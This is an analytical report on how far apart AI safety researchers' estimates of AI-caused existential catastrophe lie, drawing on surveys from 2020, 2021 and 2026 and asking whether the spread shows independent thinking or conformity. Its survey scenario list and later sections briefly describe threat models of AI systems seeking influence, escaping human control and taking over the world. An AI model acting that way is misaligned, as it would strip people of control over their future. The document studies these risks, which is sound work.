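# The spread of existential risk estimates among AI safety researchers, and what it says about conformity

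## What the estimates are, and why their spread bears on conformity

AI safety researchers study how advanced artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how people might prevent it. Many of them have estimated the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. This probability is called p(doom), a term that appeared in an online comment as early as 2010 and caught on after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in late 2022. Researchers' estimates range from a few percent or less to near certainty. People disagree about whether such a spread shows that researchers are thinking for themselves.

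In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on existential risks, polled the attendees and published the answers. In a comment under the results, a critic called the exercise an echo chamber. The critic said the organisers invite people partly because they already share a cluster of ideas, give them memos in which central figures of the cluster advocate something, poll them, and then report that the leaders of the field agree.

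One of the organisers agreed that the guest list leaned that way and that some of the most popular memos had pushed one of the priorities in question, but thought the effect was smaller than the critic claimed. Many attendees had probably answered before they read the memos, and attendees soon decided by vote which memos got the most attention. Disagreements within the field were part of the reason for running the survey. Overall, the organiser concluded that leaders and key thinkers hold a wide range of views.

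The two were partly arguing about different things. The critic was complaining about priorities, and most respondents did want more effort on scenarios in which people use AI to seize power. But their estimates of the probability of catastrophe ran from 5% to 95%. The same questionnaire could therefore be used to describe the group as mostly agreeing or as widely divided.

### The argument from spread

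Written out in steps, the organiser's kind of reply comes to this:

1. If researchers conformed to one another, their estimates would lie close together.
2. The estimates lie far apart.
3. So conformity among researchers is weak.

Conformity here means shifting one's stated or held view towards the group's because the group holds it. The organiser never stated the argument this bluntly, and said the effect that worried the critic was real. But something like these three steps must hold for a wide range of views to count as an answer to the charge of conformity.

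People seldom spell the argument out. More often they cite the range to counter the idea that the field is uniform. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a write-up of 17 interviews with people in the field, reports more opposition to the standard views than the interviewer had expected, and a field more split than outsiders might infer. In April 2026, *P(doom) ranges from 10 to 99% depending on who you ask* presented the contrast between podcast guests as a real disagreement that talk of "doomers vs optimists" oversimplifies. An employee of one AI company has said that colleagues there range from very pessimistic to optimistic and often debate, and that they broadly agree on taking the whole range seriously. These are all versions of step 2, and readers mostly make the step from there to independence on their own.

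Several writers reject this inference. *Intellectual Diversity in AI Safety* makes the sharpest objection, which is to step 1. Suppose that everyone's first contact with the subject involved "foom", the idea that an AI could improve itself very rapidly to far beyond human ability. Those who later reject foom will still think differently from someone who never heard of it, because the first reading may shape their later intuitions. On this view, two researchers can hold opposite opinions about a question that both got from the same few people. If that is right, their mistakes can be correlated even when their estimates are far apart.

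The interviews behind *Big Picture AI Safety* revealed a split field, but according to *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, four of the respondents thought that many people in the movement do not think enough for themselves. They evidently did not regard the disagreements around them as enough to show independent thinking.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reaches the conclusion by looking at social ties. Funders and researchers live and work in the same few buildings in a few cities, and many are friends or partners. The article describes the result as a bubble in which "groupthink may be mistaken for truth". (Transformer has a tie of its own, since its primary funder, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into AI work of this kind since January 2024.) The article's main example is the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, the study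 of what goes on inside a neural network, which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety attributed to the sentiments of one company's leadership and associated grantmakers. Because this example is about research topics, it gives some reason to expect conformity in the field but little evidence that the conformity would show up in p(doom) estimates.

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk*, Sempere (2023) describes feeling social pressure to accept one of the arguments behind high estimates, though he says he is largely arguing with an earlier version of himself. Such pressure would affect people's reasons before it affected their estimates, so the estimates could stay far apart for some time.

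All of this is testimony, and people in any field would probably complain that their colleagues don't think for themselves. But the other side has also offered only testimony for step 1. Nobody in these exchanges worked out how much the estimates would vary if researchers did conform.

### Independence and its neighbours

A researcher's estimate is independent if other people's estimates did not influence it. Two people can read the same papers, both arrive at 20%, and still be fully independent. One can even persuade the other, as long as the other is convinced by the reasons and not by the mere fact that someone holds the view. Groupthink, the term critics favour, is a stronger charge than conformity. It means that members of a group suppress their doubts because they care more about keeping the peace than about being right.

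People in and around AI safety had terms for this before p(doom) was a common phrase. In 2008 Rolf Nelson, commenting on the blog Overcoming Bias, complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before they factor in the opinions of others. Hal Finney raised the problem with readers, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed "independent impression". The wiki entry *Independent impression*, which traces this history, defines it as a belief formed without deferring to what others believe. Deferring means shifting towards someone's estimate because one trusts their judgment. An all-things-considered view is what a person believes after any such shifts.

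Suppose a researcher works through the arguments alone and estimates the risk at 40%, then learns that colleagues she respects say 10% and settles on 20%. Her independent impression is still 40%, while her all-things-considered view is 20%. Deferring in this way is reasonable, and if her colleagues have good judgment, 20% is probably the better number to act on. But if she reports only the 20%, a listener cannot tell how much of it reflects her own reasoning, and may count it as a separate opinion in favour of something near 10%.

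People occasionally say whether their estimate is an independent impression or an all-things-considered view. In the discussion of *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, where readers could guess the results of an earlier poll before they came out, one person gave about 4% and marked it as an all-things-considered view. Much more often, people give only a number, so a set of estimates may mix the two kinds.

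The distinction is also blurry, as Robin Hanson pointed out in 2009. If one person has just looked up a fact in an encyclopedia and another vaguely remembers looking it up long ago, it is unclear whether the second person's view is their own impression or something taken on trust. Almost everything anyone knows about the risk from future AI comes through other people's writing, so many views about that risk are similarly hard to classify.

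People defer because they trust someone's judgment, but they conform just to match the group. Both pull estimates together, and they look alike from the outside. So if the estimates had been close together, that would not have proved conformity either. Sensible deference could have produced the agreement, and so could evidence clear enough to lead everyone to a similar estimate.

### What the number covers, and whose numbers count

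"Doom" can mean different outcomes. The organiser of that earlier poll asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because too little technical safety research was done. Apart from the stated cause, this wording is close to a definition of existential catastrophe. Disempowerment is a permanent loss of human control over the future, which need not involve extinction. The organisers of the 2026 survey combined extinction and disempowerment in one question, and some respondents remarked that losing control would not have to be a catastrophe if what people value survived.

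*"Existential risk from AI" survey results* gave respondents one box to tick if they had done a lot of technical AI safety research and another if they had done a lot of governance research or strategy analysis on very advanced AI. This report counts anyone who could honestly tick either box as an AI safety researcher, whatever risk estimate they give, because a definition that required people to be worried would build in some of the agreement from the start.

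Any such test depends on who is counted as an expert. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* objected that this takes many subjective decisions, and that the choice of interviewees there favoured people focused on technical work. The respondents of the 2026 survey were "leaders and key thinkers", and some of them probably run organisations and do little research.

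The test leaves out Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who is often cited for the bottom of the range. A chart in the JLW Newsletter (2026), for example, runs from near zero for LeCun to near certainty for Yudkowsky. In reply to commenters, bardoonii, who wrote the podcast comparison, conceded that LeCun and others who think the framing is wrong seldom appear on AI safety podcasts, and that when they do, they dispute the premise instead of giving a number. A more basic reason for leaving him out is that he made his name building AI systems and disputes the case for worry from outside safety research, and an outsider's disagreement cannot rebut the charge that safety researchers conform with one another.

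### Odds, log odds and what the same evidence does

Percentages are a poor ruler for comparing these estimates. Going from 50% to 51% takes hardly any evidence. Going from 0.1% to 1.1% takes a lot, though both moves are one percentage point. Odds handle this better. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, p/(1−p), and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that. Here are the lowest, middle and highest answers from the 2026 survey on all three scales:

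| Probability | Odds | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| 25% | 1 to 3 | −1.10 |
| 95% | 19 to 1 | +2.94 |

Suppose all three respondents learn something that is three times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that is not. Each multiplies their odds by three, so the first goes from 5% to about 14%, the second from 25% to 50%, and the third from 95% to just over 98%. These changes look very different in percentage points, but each is an increase of 1.10 in log odds, the natural logarithm of three. Log odds also show disagreements at the low end that percentages hide. It would take stronger evidence to bring together someone at 0.1% and someone at 1% than someone at 5% and someone at 25%.

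Log odds can also show how conformity would affect a range of estimates. Suppose two researchers' independent impressions are 5% and 95%. The midpoint in log odds is zero, or 50%. If each researcher moves halfway to it, their estimates become about 19% and 81%. This is a great deal of conformity, since it halves the distance between them in log odds. Yet an observer who saw only the new figures would very likely report that opinions range widely.

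### When a wide spread is evidence

The "three times as likely" above is a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. An observation favours the first hypothesis over the rival only when this ratio is above one, so an observation that fits both equally well favours neither.

People have interpreted the field's disagreements in opposite ways. The organiser of the 2026 survey took the variety as a reassuring sign. Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, two of the founders of the AI company Mechanize, instead suspect motivated reasoning, because safety researchers arrive at the same worried conclusion by so many different arguments.

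How strongly the spread supports independence depends on the alternative hypothesis, as some invented figures show. Suppose researchers who reason independently would produce a range as wide as the real one 80% of the time, and researchers who all lean towards a single field-wide opinion would do so 20% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 4, so someone who began at even odds should move to 4 to 1, or 80%, in favour of independence, which is a substantial change.

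The rival hypothesis could instead be that researchers conform to their own camp, a group whose estimates and reasons resemble one another's more than those of the rest of the field. If one camp is alarmed and the other fairly relaxed, the field might produce an equally wide range 70% of the time. The ratio then drops to 8 to 7, and someone who began at even odds ends up at 53%, so the same spread gives them almost no reason to favor either hypothesis.

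## How far apart the estimates of AI safety researchers are

People in the AI safety field have surveyed their colleagues on the probability of catastrophe at least three times, in 2020, 2021 and 2026. The surveys were small, and no two used the same question. They are still better evidence of how widely estimates vary than lists of famous people's numbers, because they include people who are less well known.

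### Three surveys of the field

The oldest survey, described in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), dates from August 2020. It went to 135 researchers, most of them at organisations that study AI safety or governance, such as MIRI, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, and 75 (56%) replied. The organisers wanted people who had taken the time to form their own views of the risk, so any bias in the sample is probably towards independent thinkers.

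They counted a catastrophe as due to AI if people could have avoided it by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. This includes a war that would not have happened without AI, and a future where humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. Their write-up covers the routes to catastrophe but not the overall probabilities, which one of the organisers gave in a forum discussion.

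In May 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI sent two questions to about 117 people. One was the question about too little technical safety research. The other asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended. Bensinger wrote directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI, while contacts at OpenAI, DeepMind, FHI, CHAI and the funder Open Philanthropy passed the questions to their colleagues. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* reports that 44 people replied, or about 38%.

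The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security asked attendees in February 2026 how likely human extinction or permanent human disempowerment was before 2100. The question did not mention AI, so the answers may include some risk from other causes. The organisers published the answers of the 59 people who consented.

| Survey | Replies | What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
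| August 2020 | 75 of 135 | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% |
| August 2020 | 75 of 135 | Existential catastrophe due to AI within 50 years | 5% | 12% |
| May 2021 | 44 of about 117 | Future drastically worse through too little technical safety research | 20% | about 30% |
| May 2021 | 44 of about 117 | Future drastically worse because AI does not do what its deployers intended | 30% | about 40% |
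| February 2026 | 59 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |

The 2020 and 2021 surveys were only nine months apart and went to several of the same organisations. Differences in wording, answer options and respondents probably explain much of the gap between their medians, so the medians are not good evidence of a trend.

In every row the mean is well above the median, because a minority with very high estimates pulls it up. In 2020, for instance, half of the respondents gave 10% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 36% for the mean to reach 23%.

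The 2020 respondents also estimated the risk if people aligned with longtermism, effective altruism or rationality put no further money or work into AI safety and governance. The median estimate rose from 10% to 25%. Much of the field grew out of these movements, so respondents seem to have thought that their own community was reducing the risk by a lot. That belief is flattering to the community, though it could also be true.

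### The individual answers

Among the 2021 answers that Bensinger quotes, the lowest pair of estimates is 1.9% and 2%, and the highest is 98% and 96%. The respondent who gave the lowest pair also put the chance that humanity ever builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) at about 94%, so the low estimates evidently didn't come from doubting that AGI will exist.

Bensinger quotes only people who left substantive comments, and he noticed that respondents with high estimates left more of these comments. The lowest answer in the full set could therefore be below 1.9%.

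One respondent gave ranges of 10% to 50% for the question about technical research and 10% to 90% for the question about AI systems' behaviour. Many others said that their probabilities were unstable, or that they might answer differently if they spent more time on the questions. The gap between any two respondents would probably have been somewhat different if Bensinger had asked again a month later.

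Bensinger had made a prediction in 2017 that he could now check. He had guessed that at least 80% of the safety researchers at MIRI, FHI, CHAI, OpenAI and DeepMind would put more than 10% on a permanent and drastic loss of value through unsolved technical problems. Of the 19 respondents who fitted the description, 11 did, or 58%. He thought this partly reflected changes in the field since 2017, but also that it cast doubt on his original claim. (At least two of the eight who fell short had answered exactly 10%, so he would have missed by less with a slightly lower bar.)

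In *Predict responses to the "existential risk from AI" survey*, the commenter whose own estimate was about 4% guessed too low, expecting a median of 6% and a mean of 14% on the question about technical research. The actual figures were 20% and about 30%. So two people who followed the field closely misjudged their colleagues' estimates in opposite directions. At least in 2021, there does not seem to have been a well-known consensus number for people to conform to.

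The 2026 answers, from people who lead work on existential risk, ran from 5% to 95%. Answers in the twenties were the most common, but a quarter of respondents gave 14% or below and another quarter gave 50% or above. Nine people, or 15%, gave 70% or more. The standard deviation was 24 percentage points, not far below the 29 or so expected if respondents had picked numbers from 0 to 100 at random.

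### Disagreement about how it would happen

Two people can both say 20% and expect different catastrophes. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked about this directly. They told respondents to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and a catch-all for anything else:

- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable enough to take over the world. The survey labelled this "Superintelligence", after Nick Bostrom's book.
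- Developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence, and the systems later fail catastrophically.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some influence over the future.
- Developments in AI lead to a war that causes the catastrophe.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

The median probabilities for these five scenarios were all between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for other scenarios was 20%. Respondents disagreed a lot, which the medians don't show. For each scenario, at least one respondent gave 70% or more, while 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two of the scenarios.

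Clarke and colleagues also calculated that if the field had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different option, the average distance from the mean would have been about 28 percentage points for every option. The actual distances were between 9 and 18 points. Researchers were far from total polarisation, but they disagreed a good deal given that their average answers were only 15% to 25%.

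The respondents were also not very sure of their answers. On a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die), the median respondent chose 2.

This is better evidence of independence than the spread in p(doom) alone. If researchers had mostly adopted a standard story along with a number, one scenario should have dominated. The obvious candidate was "Superintelligence", which had received far more scrutiny than the rest, but it didn't dominate. However, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate of that scenario since their first year in the field. This shared shift could mean that they all met the same good objections, or that the scenario went out of fashion. The organisers suggest another explanation, that people had come to think other scenarios would happen first.

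### A later survey, and the wider profession

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, but the survey does not extend the series. Only about 9% of the experts were safety researchers, most of whom came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, and Field asked how much people agreed with statements instead of asking for probabilities. The averages for safety researchers are all multiples of one seventh, so they are probably based on seven people's answers.

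On average, the safety researchers rated their agreement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated at 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. A gap that large can show up even in a tiny sample, but the sample is too small to show how much the safety researchers differed among themselves.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a much larger 2023 survey of AI researchers in general, in which 1,321 answered a question about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The 2026 summit attendees had a median five times as high, on a fairly similar question. Estimates were higher still among the audience at the Harvard event, who had chosen to attend an event about existential risk from AI. Before the speakers began, the median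 audience member chose the band from 40% to 60%, and the mean was about 50%.

### What researchers have said in public

Estimates attributed to named people are a worse guide to the spread, because people with striking numbers get more attention and compilers copy numbers from one list to another. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, give estimates for twelve people and cite Wikipedia, Field and PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also takes estimates from PauseAI. Two lists may therefore agree only because they share a source.

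People also report the most pessimistic researchers' estimates loosely. For the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, Field gives 99%, citing a 2024 post by him, while Grey and Segerie give 99.9%. For Yudkowsky, Grey and Segerie give more than 95%. In *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a New York Times profile, the reporter recalls that Yudkowsky, at their first meeting, put the chance that AI would kill the reporter at 99.5%.

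The table leaves out company leaders and others who are not mainly safety researchers.

| Person | Estimate | Log odds | Event and date, where known | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99% or 99.9% | +4.6 or +6.9 | Existential catastrophe; 99% in 2024 | Field; Grey and Segerie |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | 99.5% | +5.3 | AI kills the reporter; published 2025 | The New York Times |
| Dan Hendrycks | over 80% | over +1.4 | Listed 2025 | Grey and Segerie |
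| Daniel Kokotajlo | 70% | +0.8 | Listed 2025 | *The Economics of p(doom)* |
| Holden Karnofsky | 50% | 0 | Listed 2025 | Grey and Segerie |
| Paul Christiano | 46% | −0.2 | Listed 2025 | Grey and Segerie |
| Buck Shlegeris | about 35% | −0.6 | AI takeover within ten years; 2026 | His own forum comment |
| Yoshua Bengio | 20% | −1.4 | Listed 2025 | Grey and Segerie |
| Will MacAskill | 10–20% | −2.2 to −1.4 | Podcast; compiled 2026 | Comparison of podcast guests |
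| Toby Ord | about 10% | −2.2 | By 2100; 2020 | *The Economics of p(doom)* |

Some rows in the table are less reliable than they look. The comparison of podcast guests mentioned earlier lists Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027*, at around 20% instead of 70%. He may have changed his mind, or one of the two figures may be wrong. At 20%, his estimate would drop below those of three other people in the table and match Bengio's.

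Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom) estimates. In the thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, he complains that he spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up AI timelines at parties, only for them to start trading p(doom) instead. He would rather ask people what minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. He is clearly pessimistic, though. Lawfare quotes his 2022 statement that survival "is unattainable" and judges that his outlook has stayed much the same since. But because he thinks the numbers are uninformative, he probably doesn't attach much meaning to the difference between 95% and 99.5%.

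The most useful row is the one for Shlegeris, who runs the safety organisation Redwood Research. He wrote under the results of the 2026 survey that he puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at 35%. He added that he mostly agrees with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about the effects of a takeover. Greenblatt guesses that it would kill about half of the people alive in expectation, and that literal human extinction would follow within 300 years about 25% of the time. Multiplying 35% by 25% gives roughly a 9% chance of extinction through such a takeover. A reader could therefore accurately list Shlegeris's estimate as 35% or 9%, depending on whether they count takeover or only extinction.

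### Is anyone in the field below 1%?

On Grey and Segerie's list of estimates, the only people below 1% are LeCun and Marc Andreessen, a technology investor. Neither is a safety researcher, and the next lowest estimate is 10%. People often say that estimates run from zero, or from under 1%, to near certainty. Grey and Segerie give a similar range, and Field introduces the disagreement by contrasting Yampolskiy's 99% with LeCun's estimate of effectively zero.

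The lowest estimates are higher inside the field than outside it. Nobody in the 2026 survey answered below 5%. The lowest answer that Bensinger quotes from 2021 is 1.9%, and the commenter who tried to predict his results put the risk at about 4%.

The 2020 survey is less conclusive. Respondents picked from a list of probabilities that started at 0.0001% and had five options below 1%, so anyone who thought the risk was tiny could easily have said so. The organisers released only the mean and median, and both are compatible with a handful of respondents having picked one of those low options.

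Estimates below 1% are easy to find in a wider group. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts on various risks and superforecasters (people with top records on short-range forecasting questions) estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Even excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, 5% of the estimates were below about one in a million. The 95th percentile was 37%.

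For safety researchers, the evidence supports a range from about 2%, or perhaps somewhat lower, to over 99%. A range that starts under 1% describes the public argument about AI, in which LeCun is prominent. The two ranges differ by a percentage point or two at the low end, and how much that matters depends on the scale used to compare them.

### The same spread on two scales

| Comparison | Distance in percentage points | Distance in log odds |
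|---|---|---|
| Middle half of the 2026 respondents (14% to 50%) | 36 | 1.8 |
| All 2026 respondents (5% to 95%) | 90 | 5.9 |
| Quoted 2021 answers about technical research (1.9% to 98%) | 96 | 7.8 |
| Lowest quoted 2021 answer to Yampolskiy's higher figure (1.9% to 99.9%) | 98 | 10.9 |
| LeCun's listed figure to Yampolskiy's higher figure (0.01% to 99.9%) | just under 100 | 16.1 |

In percentage points, the last four rows are almost equally wide. Each covers nearly the whole scale, and adding LeCun to the safety researchers barely changes the range. In log odds, the last row is nearly three times as wide as the range of the 2026 survey, and LeCun alone accounts for about a third of that row's width.

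Distances in log odds also measure how much evidence it would take to move one person to another's estimate. Someone at 14% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about six to reach 50%, which a single good argument might supply. Going from 5% to 95% would take a ratio of 361, and going from LeCun's figure to Yampolskiy's would take a ratio of about ten million.

This makes the middle of the field look much less divided. Half of the 2026 respondents' estimates are within a factor of six of one another in odds, even though the question is about an unprecedented event.

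Log odds, however, can exaggerate small differences near 0% and 100%. The two figures reported for Yampolskiy, 99% and 99.9%, are less than one percentage point apart. In log odds they are 2.3 apart, which is more than the range covered by the middle half of responses to the 2026 survey. It is hard to believe that so much evidence separates the two figures. The same problem affects the low estimates reported for LeCun. Field cites a 2023 post of his for "less than 1%", but Grey and Segerie give less than 0.01%. In log odds, the step from 1% down to 0.01% is about as large as the step from 1% up to 50%.

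The full range in log odds is therefore a poor measure of spread, since it depends on the most extreme people and on how casually they, or whoever quoted them, chose the last digit. The interquartile range is much more reliable, and for the 2026 survey it is 1.8 in log odds. If the answers followed a bell curve on that scale, their standard deviation would be about 1.3, so a typical respondent's odds would differ from the median by a factor of about four.

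The median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, compared with 25% among the summit attendees. In odds, these differ by a factor of about six, which is also roughly the factor between the summit attendees' own lower and upper quartiles. The two questions were not identical, but a cautious safety leader and an alarmed one seem to be about as far apart as a typical safety leader and a typical AI researcher.

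## How much of the spread comes from the questions

Two people at the 2026 summit could have expected the same future and still given very different answers. For example, both might have expected humans to lose control to AI systems that went on promoting human values, but only one might have counted this as permanent disempowerment. Some of the spread in p(doom) may therefore come from different readings of the question rather than different beliefs about AI.

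### What the questions leave open

The 2026 respondents interpreted disempowerment in several ways. One didn't count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if no humans like today's existed. Another said extinction was less than 10% likely and disempowerment was a significant possibility, but disempowerment might not make the future bad. A third found the term hard to define and wondered how much control most people have over their time even today.

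Questions also differ in which causes they count. The 2020 survey by Clarke and colleagues included war, misuse, and humanity surviving but using AI poorly. A reader objected that this combined using AI too much with using it too little. One of the organisers defended the combination because people could avoid either outcome by making different decisions about AI, but agreed that the instructions should have made it clear. The median respondent attributed a total of 50% of the risk to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI systems take control. If asked only about those scenarios, a typical respondent might have given an estimate about half as high.

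Deadlines have less consistent effects. In 2020, a 50-year deadline halved the median. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in the large 2023 survey of AI researchers, adding "within the next 100 years" to a question about extinction or severe disempowerment left the median at 5% and lowered the mean only from 16.2% to 14.4%. Perhaps the researchers expected nearly all the risk to fall within a century. The effect could also have been weaker because each of them saw only one version of the question. The 2020 respondents estimated the risk both with and without a deadline, which would have drawn their attention to it.

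A question's deadline can also change how far apart the answers are. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, discusses a survey in which AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within the next few years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10. For extinction by 2100, all but two of the experts gave estimates between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. The range for the shorter deadline was far wider in log odds but much narrower in percentage points.

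In the 2023 survey, some researchers also estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, while others estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would do so. The median was 5% for AI advances in general and 10% for loss of control, even though loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause these outcomes and so can't be the more probable cause. The 2022 survey had the same two medians, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The median for loss of control is probably higher because naming a specific cause makes a catastrophe easier to imagine.

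Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, made a related complaint in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He said the survey's speculation about extinction specified no mechanism and left unclear how capable the AI would be or when. He called such notions vague and hyped-up, and thought they distracted from more urgent problems. Judging by the two wordings, though, specifying a mechanism might have raised the estimates.

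When the 2023 respondents divided 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, they gave extremely bad outcomes a mean of 9%, compared with means between 14% and 19% on the direct questions about extinction or disempowerment. For the first question, they also had to assume that advanced AI will exist, which should have raised their estimates because it removes the futures in which nobody builds it. Having to leave room for good outcomes seems to have lowered the estimates by more than the assumption raised them.

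Assuming that AGI is developed would make little difference to many safety researchers' estimates. The 2021 respondent who gave the lowest quoted estimates put the chance of AGI at about 94%, so the assumption would raise an estimate of 2% only to about 2.1%. It matters more for Toby Ord's 10%. In the discussion of *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, a commenter who kept a database of published estimates noted that Ord was considering only the next 100 years and thought AGI had a substantial chance of arriving later.

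The same commenter found other mismatches in the database. An estimate by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith covered one type of scenario up to 2070, and one by Paul Christiano covered only one type of alignment failure. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* likewise warns readers to compare its numbers carefully, since definitions, deadlines and conditions vary. Because of these differences, lists of named people's estimates probably exaggerate disagreement.

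### One respondent, two answers

People can interpret the same survey question differently. Several respondents to Bensinger's 2021 survey, quoted in his write-up, volunteered a second number for a different reading of the question. Their comments show how much a person's estimate can change with the reading even when their beliefs stay the same.

| Answer given | Answer on another reading | What the other reading changes | Change in log odds |
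|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 15% | Leaves out futures that disappoint only because AI never becomes advanced enough | 1.7 |
| 96% | 85% | Does not count a disaster as unintended if the deployers didn't care what happened | 1.4 |
| 15% | about 30% | Lets the imagined safety researchers build the AI instead of handing over a blueprint | 0.9 |
| 56% | 38% | Takes "what the people deploying them wanted" literally, even where their wishes were bad | 0.7 |

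The first respondent's two answers are almost as far apart as the lower and upper quartiles of the 2026 survey, which differ by 1.8 in log odds. Another 2021 respondent was unsure whether a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been meant a ruined world or a wonderful one that could have been far better. This person tried to compromise between the two readings and answered 20%, so the answer is not an estimate for either one.

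A rough calculation suggests how much of the spread such readings could produce. Suppose everyone in a group has the same beliefs, but half read the question one way and half the other. If the readings differ by 1.2 in log odds, the average of the four changes in the table, the group's answers will have a standard deviation of 0.6. If they differ by 1.7, the standard deviation will be about 0.87. The 2026 answers had a standard deviation of roughly 1.3. Variances add when readings are unrelated to beliefs, so the different readings would account for about 20% of the 2026 variance in the first case and 45% in the second.

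These percentages are probably too high for a typical respondent, because people who noticed that their answer depended heavily on the wording had more reason to comment. But a question can have more than two readings, and some people may have misread it without noticing.

Ambiguity explains much less of the gap between the extremes, where two respondents really do disagree. The one who answered 96% would still have said 85% on the other reading, and the odds at 85% are almost 280 times the odds at 2%, the lowest quoted answer to the same question.

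### Why the 2020 and 2021 medians differ

The 2020 median was 10%, while the 2021 median for the question about AI systems' behaviour was 30%. The 2020 question covered more causes, so its median should have been higher, as one of its organisers pointed out. If about half of the 10% came from misaligned AI, the fairer comparison is between 5% and 30%, which differ by a factor of about eight in odds.

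The two groups overlapped, but only Bensinger approached OpenAI and DeepMind. Clarke and colleagues approached eight organisations that he did not, along with some independent researchers.

Of the respondents who gave an affiliation, 5 out of 27 (19%) worked at MIRI in 2021, compared with 1 out of 43 (2%) in 2020. The MIRI staff who responded in 2021 gave a mean answer of 80% to the question about AI systems' behaviour. About 15% of the people Bensinger contacted that year worked at MIRI, so the MIRI share of respondents rose because he invited more of them, not because they replied at an unusual rate.

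Removing the five MIRI respondents would lower the 2021 mean from about 40% to about 35%. Some respondents who gave no affiliation might also have worked at MIRI. Removing both groups lowers the mean to 28%, not far above the 23% of 2020, but lowers the median only from 30% to 26%. MIRI can therefore explain much of the difference between the means but very little of the difference between the medians. The addition of OpenAI staff can't explain the difference between the medians either, since their median was also 26% and their mean only about 21%.

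The wording is a more likely explanation. The organiser of the 2020 survey suggested that some respondents had taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction despite the definition provided, and that "drastically less than it could have been" sounds more likely even though it should mean much the same. The respondent who moved from 50% to 15% is some evidence for this. If wording had affected everyone that strongly, it would explain most of the gap, but most of the quoted comments report no effect that large.

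The answer formats differed too. Bensinger let people type any probability, while Clarke and colleagues offered 33 options. Fourteen of these were below 10% and only two, 95% and 100%, were above 90%. Bensinger argued that so many low options would make low answers seem normal. The middle option was 20%, so someone who treated the middle of the list as a moderate view would have answered well below 50%. The median answer, 10%, was two places below the middle option.

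A long list of low-probability options makes sense on a log-odds scale, but the form had no equally fine steps near the top, so Yampolskiy would have had to choose between 95% and certainty.

A form like this could pull moderate answers down while leaving very high ones alone, which would lower the median more than the mean. That roughly matches what remains after removing MIRI and the people without an affiliation. This match is only suggestive, because nobody gave the same researchers both forms, and Bensinger doubted that listing the low options first had mattered much.

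He was more worried about his own influence. He works at MIRI, many respondents would have known that he considered the risk high, and some had probably followed the forum argument that led to the survey. Some respondents also gave their names, which he removed before publishing the answers. Raising an estimate to please him would be conformity to the person asking, not to the other respondents. The organiser of the 2020 survey thought this was part of the explanation. It's hard to say how large a part, but people at other organisations would have had less reason to please him, and their median was still 26%.

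Pressure not to sound alarmist would instead lower estimates. Bensinger argued that people who call a risk small but worrying sound like sober scientists, while people who call it large sound like crackpots. Researchers may also fear causing a panic. Another commenter felt uneasy in the 2020 survey about giving 65% to things that reputable colleagues would probably put at 10%, but did so anyway. In conversation, the same person twice gave unusually low probabilities for the arrival of advanced AI to people who might be put off by high ones, and noticed only afterwards.

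This pressure may well affect what researchers say in public, but it is a weak explanation for the gap between the surveys, because respondents to both answered privately. The commenter with the database replied that if the pressure were strong, anonymous surveys should produce higher estimates than public statements do, yet three earlier anonymous surveys had all produced much lower estimates than Bensinger's.

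The most likely explanation for the difference between the medians is a mixture of wording, answer options and chance, given samples of 75 and 44. Researchers need not have changed their minds between August 2020 and May 2021.

### Percentages or odds

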